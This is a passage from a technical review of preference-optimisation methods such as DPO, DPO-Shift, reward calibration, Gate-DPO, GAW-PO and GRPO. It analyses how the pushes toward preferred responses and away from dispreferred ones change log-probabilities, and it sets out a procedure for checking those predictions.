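Letter answers made up only 0.9% of the pool, so 3.7 times that share is about 3.3% of the selection, or roughly 450 of 13,533 examples. The pool had about 2,400 letter answers, and a method that matched only the letter format would have selected them all. Long answers, however, fell from 68% of the pool to roughly 14% of the selection for MMLU. LESS therefore strongly favoured short answers for this target, but the exact format was far from the only factor.

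The controlled experiment is more convincing, though its answers are extremely short. When the whole answer is "B" or "True", the loss covers hardly any of the content, so it isn't surprising that the gradient mostly reflects the choice between a few symbols. Longer answers that include the reasoning might give a different result.

Kim and colleagues accept that data in the right format often improves benchmark scores, and object only to how gradient similarity is interpreted. Gradient similarity predicts how a training step on one example changes the loss on another. If learning a format lowers that loss, a high similarity score is correct as a prediction, even though it would mislead someone looking for examples of a skill. Ren and Sutherland found that training on one ChatGPT-written text makes others more likely, whatever their meaning, which suggests that form has real effects of this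 kind.

Defenders of the semantic interpretation can also cite studies in which the pretraining documents that most influenced a model's output were related to it in increasingly abstract ways. Kim and colleagues reply that the gradients of finetuning examples may behave differently from those of pretraining documents. In the OLMo 2 results, which are closer to preference training, removing the 3,000 pairs with the most similar gradients halved a behaviour that isn't marked by any particular word or format. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt and often have the same form, so some of the effect of form may cancel when DPO subtracts one score vector from the other, but nobody in this debate has measured whether it does.

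### Choosing a method

To find pairs that lower the probability of their own preferred response, a developer can start with the CHES score because it takes only one forward pass over the data. They can check the score by computing the exact quantity, $\langle s_w,s_l\rangle-\|s_w\|^2$, for a few hundred pairs from across the ranking. If the two measures rank these pairs differently, the score's assumptions don't suit that model or dataset. The length-normalised version of the score is safer for deciding which pairs to remove.

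Activation scores take less compute than gradients, and they are the better choice when someone can write clear examples with and without the behaviour and the training examples responsible are likely to resemble it. Gradients are worth the extra compute when those training examples may look nothing like the behaviour, as with the wrong mathematics, or when the aim is to predict a change in log-probability and trace it to one of the two forces.

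Any comparison of methods should include plain word search. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia abstracts and looked for the training text that mattered most to each sentence the model wrote. To test each method, they took one gradient step on its top-ranked text and measured how much the sentence's probability changed. The average change was 159% for a standard word search, 134% for their own method and 4% for TrackStar, which uses gradient similarity. Their method did better than word search when they ranked more than one text, and when the question was about style and the model was trained on novels.

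Of these methods, only retraining directly shows what happens without the examples. Retraining once for each of 378,341 pairs is impractical, but removing a whole group takes a single run. That run should be compared with several that each remove a random group of the same size, because OLMo 2's results varied noticeably between random removals. The group may still be responsible even if removing it has a small effect, because near copies of its examples may remain in the data.

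Removing everything from a suspect source avoids some of that problem. The preferred responses in OLMo 2's data came from 20 language models, some of which appeared unusually often at the top of the rankings. When Xiao and Aranguri removed all the data from the four models most over-represented in the probing ranking, the compliance rate fell to 2.33%. With a variant that scores each pair by its closest match among the 150 behaviour examples, the rate fell to 1.17%, the lowest in any of their experiments. However, removing four sources may discard many more than 30,000 pairs.

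## Changing one force to test the explanation

Removing a training pair removes both of its forces, so a more precise test keeps the pair and changes only one force. Many proposed improvements to DPO do this. They are usually meant to produce a better model, but each also tests the explanation, because we can use the equations for $\Delta\ell_w$ and $\Delta\ell_l$ to predict how the new rule should change the two log-probabilities.

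To confirm the explanation, an experiment has to show that the preferred response's log-probability moves as predicted, not only that the model improves, and it has to rule out simpler causes. The simplest is that the new rule makes smaller updates. In the running example, where the squared lengths of the score vectors are 4 and 9 and their inner product is 5, a DPO step changes the preferred response's log-probability by −1 and the rejected response's by −4, in units of $\eta d$. Halving the learning rate changes them by −0.5 and −2. The preferred response falls less and the margin grows less, but both log-probabilities still fall. Smaller updates therefore can't easily explain a preferred response whose log-probability rises where it used to fall, or ends higher at the same margin.

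### An SFT term

Adding an SFT term with a fixed weight $\lambda$, as CPO does, strengthens the push towards the preferred response. In the running example, the preferred response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely only while $\lambda$ is between $d/4$ and $4d/5$, where $d$ is the coefficient that the two responses share. Both limits fall as the margin grows, because $d$ shrinks. In the earlier CPO example, $\lambda$ was therefore inside this range at first but above it by the end, when both responses were becoming more likely.

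Chen and colleagues observed that the dispreferred response later rose in their CPO runs. That later rise is better evidence for the equations than the rise of the preferred response, because no term in the loss rewards an increase in the dispreferred response.

### Normalised score vectors

Dividing each score vector by its own length makes the two forces equally strong. Yuan and colleagues proposed a loss based on this idea. In the running example the lengths are 2 and 3, so the step is

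$$\frac{s_w}{2}-\frac{s_l}{3}$$

The coefficients are $1/2$ and $1/3$, which makes $d_w/d_l=1.5$. The preferred response changes by $4/2-5/3=+1/3$ and the dispreferred one by $5/2-9/3=-1/2$. For any pair with cosine $\rho$, the two changes are proportional to $\|s_w\|(1-\rho)$ and $-\|s_l\|(1-\rho)$, so the preferred response rises and the dispreferred one falls unless the score vectors point in exactly the same direction. But at a cosine of 0.99, each response moves only 1% as far as its own force alone would move it. For nearly identical responses, normalising should stop the preferred response from falling without separating the pair much.

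The normalised step should also increase the margin more slowly, because the DPO step follows $s_w-s_l$, the direction that increases the margin fastest. In this example, DPO gains 1.73 in margin per unit of distance the parameters travel, and the normalised step gains 1.44. Any rule that changes the ratio gains less margin per unit of distance, so a smaller margin doesn't by itself show that the model has failed to learn the preference.

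### DPO-Shift

DPO-Shift, the method of Yang and colleagues, weakens the push against the dispreferred response. It multiplies that response's term in the loss by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\tilde\ell_w-f\,\tilde\ell_l]\big)$$

This makes $d_l=f\,d_w$, so the ratio $d_w/d_l$ is $1/f$. The table applies it to the running example, in units of $\eta d_w$.

| $f$ | Change in $\ell_w$ | Change in $\ell_l$ | Change in margin |
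|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 0.95 | −0.75 | −3.55 | +2.8 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −2.2 | +2.2 |
| 0.6 | +1 | −0.4 | +1.4 |
| 0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1 |

Yang and colleagues prove a trade-off of this kind for a single step. Under DPO-Shift, the preferred response gains an amount proportional to $(1-f)\langle s_w,s_l\rangle$ relative to DPO. A smoothed version of reward accuracy (the share of pairs whose adjusted margin is positive) falls by an amount proportional to $(1-f)(\|s_l\|^2-\langle s_w,s_l\rangle)$. Because these changes are relative to DPO, the result doesn't show that the preferred response rises. They recommend keeping $f$ close to 1 to protect the margin, and in the running example a value of 0.95 only slows the fall.

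They also measured the relevant inner products, which most papers in this area don't report. For a Llama 3-8B model after SFT, the inner product of the two score vectors was positive in 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs. A weaker push should make the preferred response more likely in those pairs and less likely in the rest. It should also slow the growth of the margin in 81.7% of pairs. In training runs with Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B, preferred responses were more likely than under DPO, and reward accuracy was slightly lower. This is reasonable support for the equations, since the prediction came from measured gradients and the likelihood of preferred responses changed as predicted.

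Mouiche and Bahi found a much smaller effect when they ran DPO-Shift on Pythia-410M. The preferred log-probability fell by 10.60, compared with 11.90 under DPO. The margin grew by 14.81, slightly more than the 14.45 under DPO, although the one-step analysis predicts that it should grow less. Over a whole run, a weaker push delays the point at which the loss flattens out, which could make up for the lost margin. The difference in margin growth may also be ordinary variation between runs.

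### Reward calibration

No fixed $f$ suits every pair, because the band of ratios that separates a pair depends on its score vectors. Chen and colleagues propose reward calibration, which moves the ratio to the middle of the band, where $d_w/d_l=\|s_l\|/\|s_w\|$. To change the ratio from its current value $r$ to this target $r^*$, the method multiplies $d_w$ by $\sqrt{r^*/r}$ and divides $d_l$ by the same number. This changes the loss's gradient but not its value.

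For DPO in the running example, $r=1$ and $r^*=1.5$. The coefficients become 1.22 and 0.82 times their old values, and the log-probabilities change by +0.82 and −1.22. For CPO, the correction is often in the opposite direction. In the earlier CPO example, the ratio had reached 2.68, so calibration would cut the push towards the preferred response by about a quarter and raise the push away from the dispreferred response by about a third.

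Estimates from a single pair are noisy, so the method uses running averages of $r$ and $r^*$, which centre the ratio for a typical pair rather than for each one. At a cosine of 5/6, the band extends only a factor of 1.2 above and below its centre. A pair whose own target differs from the average by more than that still gets coefficients outside its band.

Chen and colleagues first looked at the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses. On Pythia-2.8B without calibration, DPO and IPO often lowered both, while CPO could raise both. With calibration, training more often preserved the preferred response's log-probability and lowered the dispreferred one's, usually after a short initial phase, and the margin between them still grew. Results were similar for models from Pythia-410M to Mistral-7B.

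The CPO result is especially useful because reward calibration weakens the preferred response's push when the ratio is too high. If the preferred response only needed more protection, there would be no reason to weaken its push. The same formula strengthens the push when the ratio is too low, and a lower learning rate can't do both.

The benchmark results are a separate matter. The table gives the average score over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

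| Loss | Mistral-7B, without | Mistral-7B, with | Qwen2.5-7B, without | Qwen2.5-7B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 | 44.80 | 45.28 |
| DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 | 45.25 | 45.20 |
| CPO | 35.86 | 36.25 | 45.30 | 45.31 |
| SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 | 45.52 | 45.78 |
| DIL-BCE | 36.39 | 36.34 | 43.72 | 45.05 |
| TI-DPO | 36.20 | 36.20 | 45.07 | 45.18 |

The two large gains on Mistral-7B come from runs that had gone badly wrong. Without calibration, DPO and DDRO had the same scores on three benchmarks: 11.66 on MMLU-Pro, 29.12 on BBH and 22.70 on ARC. MMLU-Pro and ARC are multiple choice, and these scores are close to what guessing would give. Two different losses are unlikely to produce identical scores unless both models have collapsed to the same default answers. But the DPO model also solved 37.6% of the math problems in GSM8K, which a collapsed model could hardly do, so the identical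 scores may instead come from a fault in the evaluation.

Chen and colleagues used the same learning rate for every loss on a given model, and a lower rate might have fixed the DPO run without any change to the ratio. Most of the other differences are smaller than the standard errors of the individual benchmarks. SimPO on Mistral-7B scored about as well without calibration as DPO did with it.

The results for open-ended answers fit the theory better. On Pythia-2.8B, a judge model preferred answers from calibrated DPO over those from the uncalibrated version in 70.56% of comparisons. For DIL-BCE, whose ratio usually stays inside the band without calibration, the figure was 51.43%. We would expect this pattern if calibration helps by correcting the ratio, though one model and two losses are limited evidence.

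### SFT on the dispreferred responses

Ren and Sutherland keep the DPO loss the same and change the model it starts from. They extend the SFT stage to train on the dispreferred responses as well as the preferred ones. Although DPO then has to unlearn the dispreferred responses, the extra training is meant to avoid the squeezing effect, which does most damage when training pushes down a response that already has a very low probability. The two-force equations give another reason to expect an improvement: a likelier dispreferred response should have a shorter score vector and so pull the preferred one down less.

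After four epochs of DPO, the answers of the model with extended SFT beat those of the ordinary model in 69% of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge and in 60% with Claude as the judge.

Mouiche and Bahi tested the same remedy on Pythia-410M with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The table shows how log-probabilities changed relative to the SFT model. The last column covers unrelated text, such as answers to other prompts and shuffled words.

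| Training | Preferred | Dispreferred | Margin | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | +14.45 | −27.55 |
| Extended SFT, then DPO | −12.20 | −23.26 | +8.86 | −20.27 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | +8.48 | −7.82 |
| Gate-DPO, whole response | +1.17 | −7.31 | +8.48 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, least likely tokens | +1.30 | −7.60 | +8.90 | −3.86 |

The margin for extended SFT seems wrong, because the changes in the two responses imply +11.06. Either way, the preferred response fell as far as it did under ordinary DPO.

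Extended SFT can still produce better answers, because the judge evaluates text sampled from the model, while the log-probability is measured on one fixed response that the model will almost never generate. A fall of 12 in log-probability lowers that response's already tiny probability by another factor of 160,000, which has no direct effect on the text the judge evaluates. The quality of the answers depends on which likely responses gained probability. Extended SFT lowered the probability of unrelated text less than ordinary DPO did, which is consistent with weaker squeezing, and Ren and Sutherland report fewer degenerate answers. Extended SFT may therefore shift probability toward better responses without preventing the preferred response from losing probability.

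The longer SFT stage may be another reason. With two responses per prompt, the model trains on twice as much text before DPO begins. Ren and Sutherland found that more SFT beforehand makes log-probabilities fall faster during DPO, and this faster fall could cancel the benefit of a likelier dispreferred response. The two papers also evaluated different answers from different training runs, so the win rates and log-probabilities come from different models.

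### Gate-DPO

Mouiche and Bahi's own method, Gate-DPO, weakens the push against a dispreferred response once that response has become unlikely. It has the same form as DPO-Shift, but replaces the single number $f$ with a gate $g$ for each pair:

$$g=\sigma\big(\alpha(s-\tau)\big)$$

Here $s$ measures how likely the dispreferred response currently is. One version sets $s$ to the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, with $\tau=0.10$ and $\alpha=50$. At a mean probability of 0.2 the gate is 0.99, so training is almost the same as DPO. At 0.1 the gate is 0.5, and at 0.05 it is 0.08. The other version sets $s$ to the tenth percentile of the token probabilities, so a few very unlikely tokens can lower $s$ even when the rest of the response is likely. With $\tau=0.005$, this version's gate never falls below about 0.44.

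Since $d_w/d_l=1/g$, the ratio rises as the gate closes. The equations therefore predict that the preferred response will fall less or rise, and that the dispreferred response will also rise if the gate closes too far. At a gate of 0.44, the ratio is about 2.3, which is already above the band in the running example.

Both things happened. On Pythia-410M, the preferred response rose by 1.17 or 1.30 instead of falling by 11.90. It also rose in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. In LLaMA-7B, where DPO had lowered the dispreferred response by 0.88, the gate based on the least likely tokens raised it by 0.08, and by 2.17 after extended SFT. Mouiche and Bahi attribute these rises to the push towards the preferred response, which also raises similar text when the opposing push is weak.

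Gating also changed how far training went. With the whole-response gate, the margin grew by exactly as much as under IPO, which always keeps the two coefficients equal. About 84% of the difference in the preferred response between DPO and the gated run therefore also appears with IPO.

The remaining difference, from −0.95 to +1.17, is better evidence for the ratio because the sign changes at the same margin. But IPO weights pairs differently from DPO, so it is an imperfect control. A more direct test would be to check DPO's own preferred log-probability when its margin passed 8.48.

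The gate also complicates the test because it sits inside the logistic function, where it shrinks the margin used in the loss and so keeps the coefficients larger. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, and the log-probability of the preferred response has fallen by 2 and that of the dispreferred response by 30. The DPO coefficient is 0.0057 for both. With a gate of 0.5, the preferred response's coefficient is 0.0214, nearly four times as large. The dispreferred response's coefficient is half of that, 0.0107, which is still higher than under DPO, even though the gate was meant to weaken the push on that response.

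Mouiche and Bahi measured this effect. On Pythia-410M, the average coefficient fell by 43.5% during DPO and by 24.8% with the whole-response gate. The decline was slower in seven of their eight settings. This slower decline is a second possible cause of the higher preferred log-probability, separate from the change in ratio. It also means that Gate-DPO isn't just DPO with a lower learning rate. For given score vectors, though, larger coefficients with the same ratio can't turn a fall in the preferred log-probability into a rise, so the change of sign is still evidence that the ratio is responsible.

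Their comparison doesn't show that the gate has to depend on the dispreferred response's probability. The gate averaged about 0.6 to 0.7 during training, so DPO-Shift with $f$ fixed at 0.65 would weaken the push by about the same amount on average, but uniformly across pairs. If that run did equally well, singling out unlikely responses would be unnecessary. Cal-DPO, which has no gate and pulls each response towards a fixed change in log-probability, also raised the preferred response by 1.03.

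The baseline result also differs between experiments without explanation. In the experiments that vary the gate's threshold, the preferred response fell by 4.84 under DPO, not 11.90, although the model, number of pairs and number of epochs were supposedly the same. The gated version again reversed the fall, ending at +3.50, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

Judges preferred the gated models' answers in 52.0% to 68.7% of cases, depending on the model, loss and judge. All 32 comparisons favoured gating, but they used the same 30 prompts, and a win rate from 30 prompts has a standard error of about nine percentage points. The judges chose whichever answer was closer in meaning to a reference, even if both were poor. When asked to describe the sea from a beach, the DPO model called it "flat" more than 50 times in a row. The judge still chose that answer over the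 gated model's, which was about importing a photograph into a 3D modelling program.

### Penalising only some tokens

All the rules so far give every token in a dispreferred response the same coefficient. If the harm comes from tokens that the two responses share, training should be able to avoid it by excluding those tokens from the loss. Yuan and colleagues' sparse loss therefore masks some of the tokens, so that the contrast depends on the few that distinguish the responses. In their GPT-2 experiment, removing the shared ending from the data was enough to stop the preferred response's probability from falling, which supports this explanation.

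Finding the right tokens is harder in ordinary text. A number can be correct in one line of a calculation and wrong in the next, so matching identical words would protect some of the mistakes. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, compare gradients instead. For each token in the dispreferred response, they take the inner product of its gradient with a gradient for the preferred response. A large positive value means that pushing the token down would work against the preferred response. They make the same comparison with the average preferred gradient over the whole dataset, and use the larger of the two values as the token's score $s_t$. The token's weight in the loss is then

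$$w_t=\sigma\Big(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\Big)$$

Suppose a dispreferred response has three tokens with scores of 6, 1 and −3. Dividing by 6 and applying the formula gives weights of 0.27, 0.46 and 0.62. If these scores are the inner products with $s_w$, DPO's push against the response lowers the preferred one by $6+1-3=4$ units. The weights reduce this drop to 0.2, while giving all three tokens the average weight of 0.45 would reduce it only to 1.8. The targeted weights should therefore protect the preferred response much better than a uniform weight with the same average.

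The scores only approximate these inner products. Dutulescu and colleagues compute the preferred gradient with extra weight on tokens the model already predicts well, so that a few surprising tokens don't dominate. The scores therefore measure agreement with the general direction of the preferred response, not the exact effect on its log-probability. The method also computes the weights once, on the SFT model, and keeps them fixed while the real gradients change.

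They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs. On average over 11 benchmarks, GAW-PO scored 0.97 points higher than DPO and 0.65 points higher than the best competing method. When they lowered $\beta$, which lets the model move further from the reference model, DPO got sharply worse while GAW-PO continued to improve.

These results could partly come from a weaker penalty overall. The scaled score always lies between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. A token that conflicts strongly with the preferred response gets at most 73% of its DPO penalty, and an unrelated token gets 50%. GAW-PO is therefore roughly DPO-Shift with $f$ near one half, plus a correction for each token. The lower average weight alone could make it more stable at low $\beta$. To show that the gradients help, one would have to compare GAW-PO with a uniform weight of the same average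 size, and check that both benchmark scores and the probability of preferred responses rose.

### The same two forces in GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that developers often use for mathematics and code. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and each gets a reward, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. GRPO computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update multiplies each response's score vector by its advantage. It therefore pushes up the probability of correct responses, which have positive advantages, and pushes down the probability of incorrect ones, which have negative advantages.

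If a share $p$ of the responses is correct, GRPO's advantages are $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for correct responses and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for incorrect ones. With two correct responses out of eight, each correct one gets +1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58, for totals of +3.46 and −3.46. GRPO therefore gives the two groups equal total weight, much as DPO does with its two responses. When all eight responses are correct or all are incorrect, neither force exists.

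This description ignores two parts of GRPO that limit how much one update can change the model. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) argues that these parts matter little when the responses come from a model almost identical to the one being trained.

They found that GRPO can have the same problem as DPO, and named it lazy likelihood displacement. It occurs when a correct response's log-probability falls during training or rises by no more than a small threshold. The definition is broader than that of likelihood displacement because it includes these small gains.

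To find the cause, they took questions that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly. For each question, they started from the same parameters, made one GRPO update and measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct responses. They then repeated the update with all negative advantages set to zero, which removes the push against incorrect responses and leaves the push toward correct ones unchanged.

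The likelihood of correct responses generally rose much more without the negative push. For many of the questions with the smallest gains under GRPO, the increase was several times as large. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, correct responses to many questions had become less likely under GRPO. But in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the likelihood of correct responses to some questions rose less without the negative push. The equations allow for this, because pushing down an incorrect response raises a correct one when the inner product of their score vectors is negative.

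This is the most direct test of the mechanism so far because it removes one force, keeps the starting point and the responses the same, and measures the predicted quantity after a single step, before other examples can interfere. A lower learning rate can't explain the result, since the update lost only its negative push. With an optimizer such as AdamW, though, removing one force can also change the effective size of the other.

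The model itself had written the responses that training pushed down, as in Razin and colleagues' refusal training. Many of the responses that did the most harm were nearly right. In one example from Deng and colleagues, the answer was correct but in the wrong format.

However, finetuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without any negative push made its average performance 1.3% lower than with ordinary GRPO, despite putting more probability on correct answers. The push against wrong answers evidently helps the model learn, even though it holds down the probability of some correct ones.

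Deng and colleagues therefore weaken the negative push only on selected tokens. They estimate each token's effect on the correct responses in its group from the similarity of the hidden embeddings and of the model's prediction errors. This estimate is a token-level measure related to the CHES score, and it avoids computing a separate gradient for every token. The selected tokens often match key reasoning steps in the correct answers, which a wrong answer may share before it makes a mistake.

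With smaller penalties on those tokens, correct responses gained more probability, and models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters did better on mathematics benchmarks than with ordinary GRPO. The experiments also include a version that drops tokens at random, which weakens the negative push without regard to what the answers have in common. The gated and gradient-weighted losses need this kind of control too.

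## Checking the prediction and knowing its limits

Most experiments that change one force compare whole training runs, where thousands of steps, an optimizer and many other examples also affect the outcome. To test the two equations, a developer can start with one pair and one small step, where the equations should be almost exact, and then add the parts of real training one at a time.

### A checking procedure

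1. Pick a pair and a checkpoint, turn off dropout, and compute the two score vectors and the two coefficients. The equations for $\Delta\ell_w$ and $\Delta\ell_l$ then give the predicted changes at any learning rate.
2. Take a plain gradient step on that pair alone, measure both log-probabilities again, and restore the old parameters. Do this at several learning rates, halving the rate each time.
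3. Take the step with the optimizer that the training run uses, at the run's own learning rate and with the optimizer's saved state.
4. Take the same kind of step on the whole batch that contained the pair.
5. Repeat all of this at later checkpoints and for a few dozen other pairs.

For the plain steps, the ratio of each actual change to its prediction should approach 1 as the learning rate falls. Its distance from 1 should roughly halve each time the rate halves, because the prediction shrinks in proportion to the rate while the error shrinks with the square of the rate.

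Checking the optimizer and batch steps requires saving the parameters before and after the update. The inner product of $s_w$ with the actual parameter change $\Delta\theta$ predicts the change in the preferred response for any optimizer and any batch. If this prediction is right and the one from the pair's own two forces is wrong, the step was small enough, and the error in the second prediction comes from the optimizer or the other examples.

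| What the check finds | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The ratio doesn't approach 1 at small learning rates | A coding error, active dropout or rounding |
| The ratio is near 1 only at small learning rates | Curvature, so the step is too large for a linear prediction |
| The plain step agrees, but the optimizer's step doesn't | Rescaling, momentum or weight decay |
| The pair alone agrees, but the batch doesn't | Forces from other examples |
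| A prediction from the first checkpoint fails at a later one | The score vectors or coefficients have changed |

Rounding can spoil the check at small learning rates. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose values between 128 and 256 are spaced 1 apart, so a log-probability near −150 can change only in steps of 1. Rounding also erases any weight update smaller than about 0.2% of the weight. The check therefore needs 32-bit numbers for both the weights and the sum of the log-probabilities.

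### Steps that are too large

In the two-parameter model, an SFT step on answer A raises A's log-probability to first order. The table shows what happens at larger learning rates.

| Learning rate | Predicted change for A | Actual change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.01 | +0.0098 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.078 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.075 | 0.15 |
| 1 | +1 | −0.220 | −0.22 |

At a learning rate of 1, the step makes the training target, A, less likely. It raises A's logit by 1 but B's by 2, so B ends up with 73% of the probability.

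When the logits are linear in the parameters, the log-probability of any answer is a concave function of the parameters, so the actual change is never higher than the predicted one. A predicted rise can therefore turn out to be a fall, but not the reverse. In a full network, the logits are not linear in the parameters, and the actual change can be higher or lower than predicted.

Yuan and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in their GPT-2 experiment on the sentiment of tweets. When the two responses shared an ending, the preferred response lost probability, although the measured score vectors satisfied the condition for it to rise. At a cosine of 0.4, for example, the dispreferred score vector would have to be more than 2.5 times as long as the preferred one for this condition to fail. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation may be too loose.

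This explanation fits the direction of the error in the linear case, but other causes would produce the same mismatch. The condition covers only a pair's own update, while training also applies updates from other tweets, and an optimizer may rescale them all. Repeating the step on single tweets at smaller learning rates would show whether step size is the cause. If the preferred response's probability still fell at the smallest rates, curvature couldn't be the reason.

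Yuan and colleagues point out that gradient entanglement holds despite the failure, since each response's change still depends on both gradients. The failure was in the threshold that should distinguish a rise from a fall. Anyone who uses that threshold to choose a loss or filter a dataset should first check how often it predicts the correct sign at the learning rate they plan to use.

### What the optimizer changes

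The equations assume that the parameters move straight along $d_ws_w-d_ls_l$. The rescaling in Adam and AdamW can change this direction enough to reverse a prediction.

Suppose $s_w=(1,3)$ and $s_l=(5,2)$. A plain DPO step is along $s_w-s_l=(-4,1)$. The squared length of $s_w$ is 10 and its inner product with $s_l$ is 11, so the step changes the preferred response's log-probability by −1, in units of $\eta d$. If the optimizer keeps only the sign of each coordinate, the step is along $(-1,1)$ instead, and the log-probability changes by $-1+3=+2$.

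| Step | Direction | Preferred | Dispreferred | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $(-4,1)$ | −1 | −18 | +17 |
| Signs only | $(-1,1)$ | +2 | −3 | +5 |

The preferred response lost probability under the plain step because of the large first coordinate. When both coordinates are reduced to the same size, the second one, where the preferred response has the longer component, determines whether its probability rises or falls. The reversal can also go the other way. With $s_w=(1,3)$ and $s_l=(-3,4)$, the plain step raises the preferred response by 1 and the sign step lowers it by 2.

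Adam's first update is nearly a sign step. Its running averages contain only the current gradient, so each coordinate moves by the learning rate in a direction set by the sign of its gradient, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Later updates lie somewhere between a sign step and a plain gradient step, depending on how much each coordinate's gradient varies from batch to batch.

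The equations still work if we rescale the inner products in the same way. Let $P$ be the diagonal matrix of the optimizer's scaling factors. Under DPO, the preferred response then falls when

$$s_w^\top P\,s_l>s_w^\top P\,s_w$$

In the example, the sign step has scaling factors of $1/4$ and 1. The left side is $5/4+6=7.25$ and the right side is $1/4+9=9.25$, so the preferred response rises by the difference, 2. The margin is still guaranteed to grow, because its change is $(s_w-s_l)^\top P(s_w-s_l)$, which can't be negative when all scaling factors are positive.

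Momentum breaks this guarantee. With Adam's usual setting, the current batch contributes a tenth of the average gradient that the optimizer follows, and the rest comes from examples the model saw earlier. Weight decay adds movement that comes from neither force. Gradient clipping is less harmful, since it shortens the whole gradient without changing its direction.

The theory of why preferred responses lose probability during training mostly doesn't cover optimizers like Adam. Razin and colleagues analyse gradient flow, and Ren and Sutherland derive their three factors for plain gradient descent. With Adam, the kernel in Ren and Sutherland's formula also includes Adam's scaling factors, so one example's influence on another can change during training even if the ordinary kernel stays the same. Xia and colleagues' LESS already accounts for this by rescaling the gradients.

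### How stable is the kernel?

A one-step prediction needs the kernel only at the current parameters. To explain whole training curves, Ren and Sutherland assume that the ranking of one example's effects on others stays fairly stable.

They tested this directly on MNIST with 20 images of each digit. After every epoch, they computed the kernel between each pair of images, took its norm and averaged the norms by digit. The rankings were unsettled for roughly the first 30 of 1,000 epochs and fairly stable after that, even though the norms kept changing a lot. Similar digits, such as 4 and 9 or 5 and 8, stayed closely linked. They compare the last 200 epochs to finetuning because the network has learned most of the task by then and the kernel changes much more slowly.

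The comparison is reasonable, but a network that goes on learning the same digits is an easier case than a language model that moves from general text to a new set of preferences. For language models, computing the full kernel takes too much work, so Ren and Sutherland used a lower bound. The change in predictions can't be larger than the product of the three factors' sizes, which gives

$$\frac{\|\Delta\log\pi\|_F^2}{\|A\|_F^2\,\|G\|_F^2}\le\eta^2\|K\|_F^2$$

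They tracked the left side for different types of response during SFT on five kinds of target and during DPO, and described the curves as relatively stable.

This is much weaker evidence than the MNIST result. A lower bound can stay level while the kernel above it grows. The bound also uses the same changes in log-probability that the kernel is supposed to explain, so it isn't an independent measurement. In a normal training run, those changes also include the effects of other examples.

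One result conflicts with their explanation of the SFT curves, which assumed a very small kernel between normal responses and shuffled text. They report that training on normal text had a large influence on shuffled text, especially late in finetuning. This measure of influence is a lower bound on the kernel, so the kernel must be large too. A second measure, which tracks the direction of the change, was negative.

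The kernel therefore seems to link shuffled text to the training target quite strongly, in a direction that makes the shuffled text less likely. This also fits the formula better, because a kernel of zero would leave the probability of shuffled text unchanged instead of lowering it.

A more direct test, which also takes less compute, uses whole responses. At several checkpoints, the score vector of one training response is compared with those of a few dozen probe responses, and the probes are ranked by their inner products with it. This takes one backward pass per response at each checkpoint, and unlike the norm of the kernel, an inner product has a sign. If the rankings change halfway through the run, explanations based on the first checkpoint no longer apply after that point.

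### Other examples in the batch

A pair can behave as intended on its own and still see its preferred response fall when the model trains on other pairs. Razin and colleagues work out this effect for one-token responses in their simplified network. Suppose we observe prompt $x$ with preferred token $y_w$, while another pair in the dataset prefers $y_w'$ to $y_l'$ after prompt $x'$. That other pair changes the log-probability of $y_w$ in proportion to

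$$\big(\mathbb 1[y_w=y_w']-\mathbb 1[y_w=y_l']+\pi_\theta(y_l'\mid x)-\pi_\theta(y_w'\mid x)\big)\,\langle h_x,h_{x'}\rangle$$

The prompts' hidden embeddings had positive inner products throughout the subset of statements checked, in all three models. When the inner product is positive, the sign of the bracket determines whether the other pair helps or harms.

Suppose the preferred answer to $x$ is "No", and the model currently gives "No" a probability of 0.6, "Yes" 0.2 and "Never" 0.05.

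| What the other pair prefers | Value of the bracket | Effect on "No" after $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| "No" over "Yes" | $1+0.2-0.6=+0.6$ | Rises |
| "Yes" over "No" | $-1+0.6-0.2=-0.6$ | Falls |
| "Yes" over "Never" | $0.05-0.2=-0.15$ | Falls |

A fall in the probability of "No" is unsurprising when "No" is the rejected answer in the other pair. But the last pair doesn't contain "No". Training on it makes "Yes" more likely after a different prompt, and because the two prompts have similar embeddings, some probability also moves to "Yes" after $x$. This is the preference-training version of the spread to wrong prompts that Ren and Sutherland saw in SFT.

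Effects of this size are small individually, but they can add up across a batch. Suppose a pair's own forces would raise its preferred response by 1 unit, and each of the 63 other pairs in the batch lowers it by 0.02. The net change is $1-1.26=-0.26$, so a prediction from the pair alone would have the wrong sign. Kim and colleagues' comparison of one pair with a whole batch fits this pattern.

Tajwar and colleagues observed that the fall tends to be worse in larger datasets, which other examples may also explain. In a full network, pairs also interact through all the layers below the output matrix. The formula leaves out these interactions, so the batch step in the checking procedure gives a better estimate of the total effect.

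### Frozen and moving hidden states

Yuan and colleagues prove that one-token pairs behave as intended when the hidden states are frozen. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, where the hidden states could also change, such pairs failed to behave as intended.

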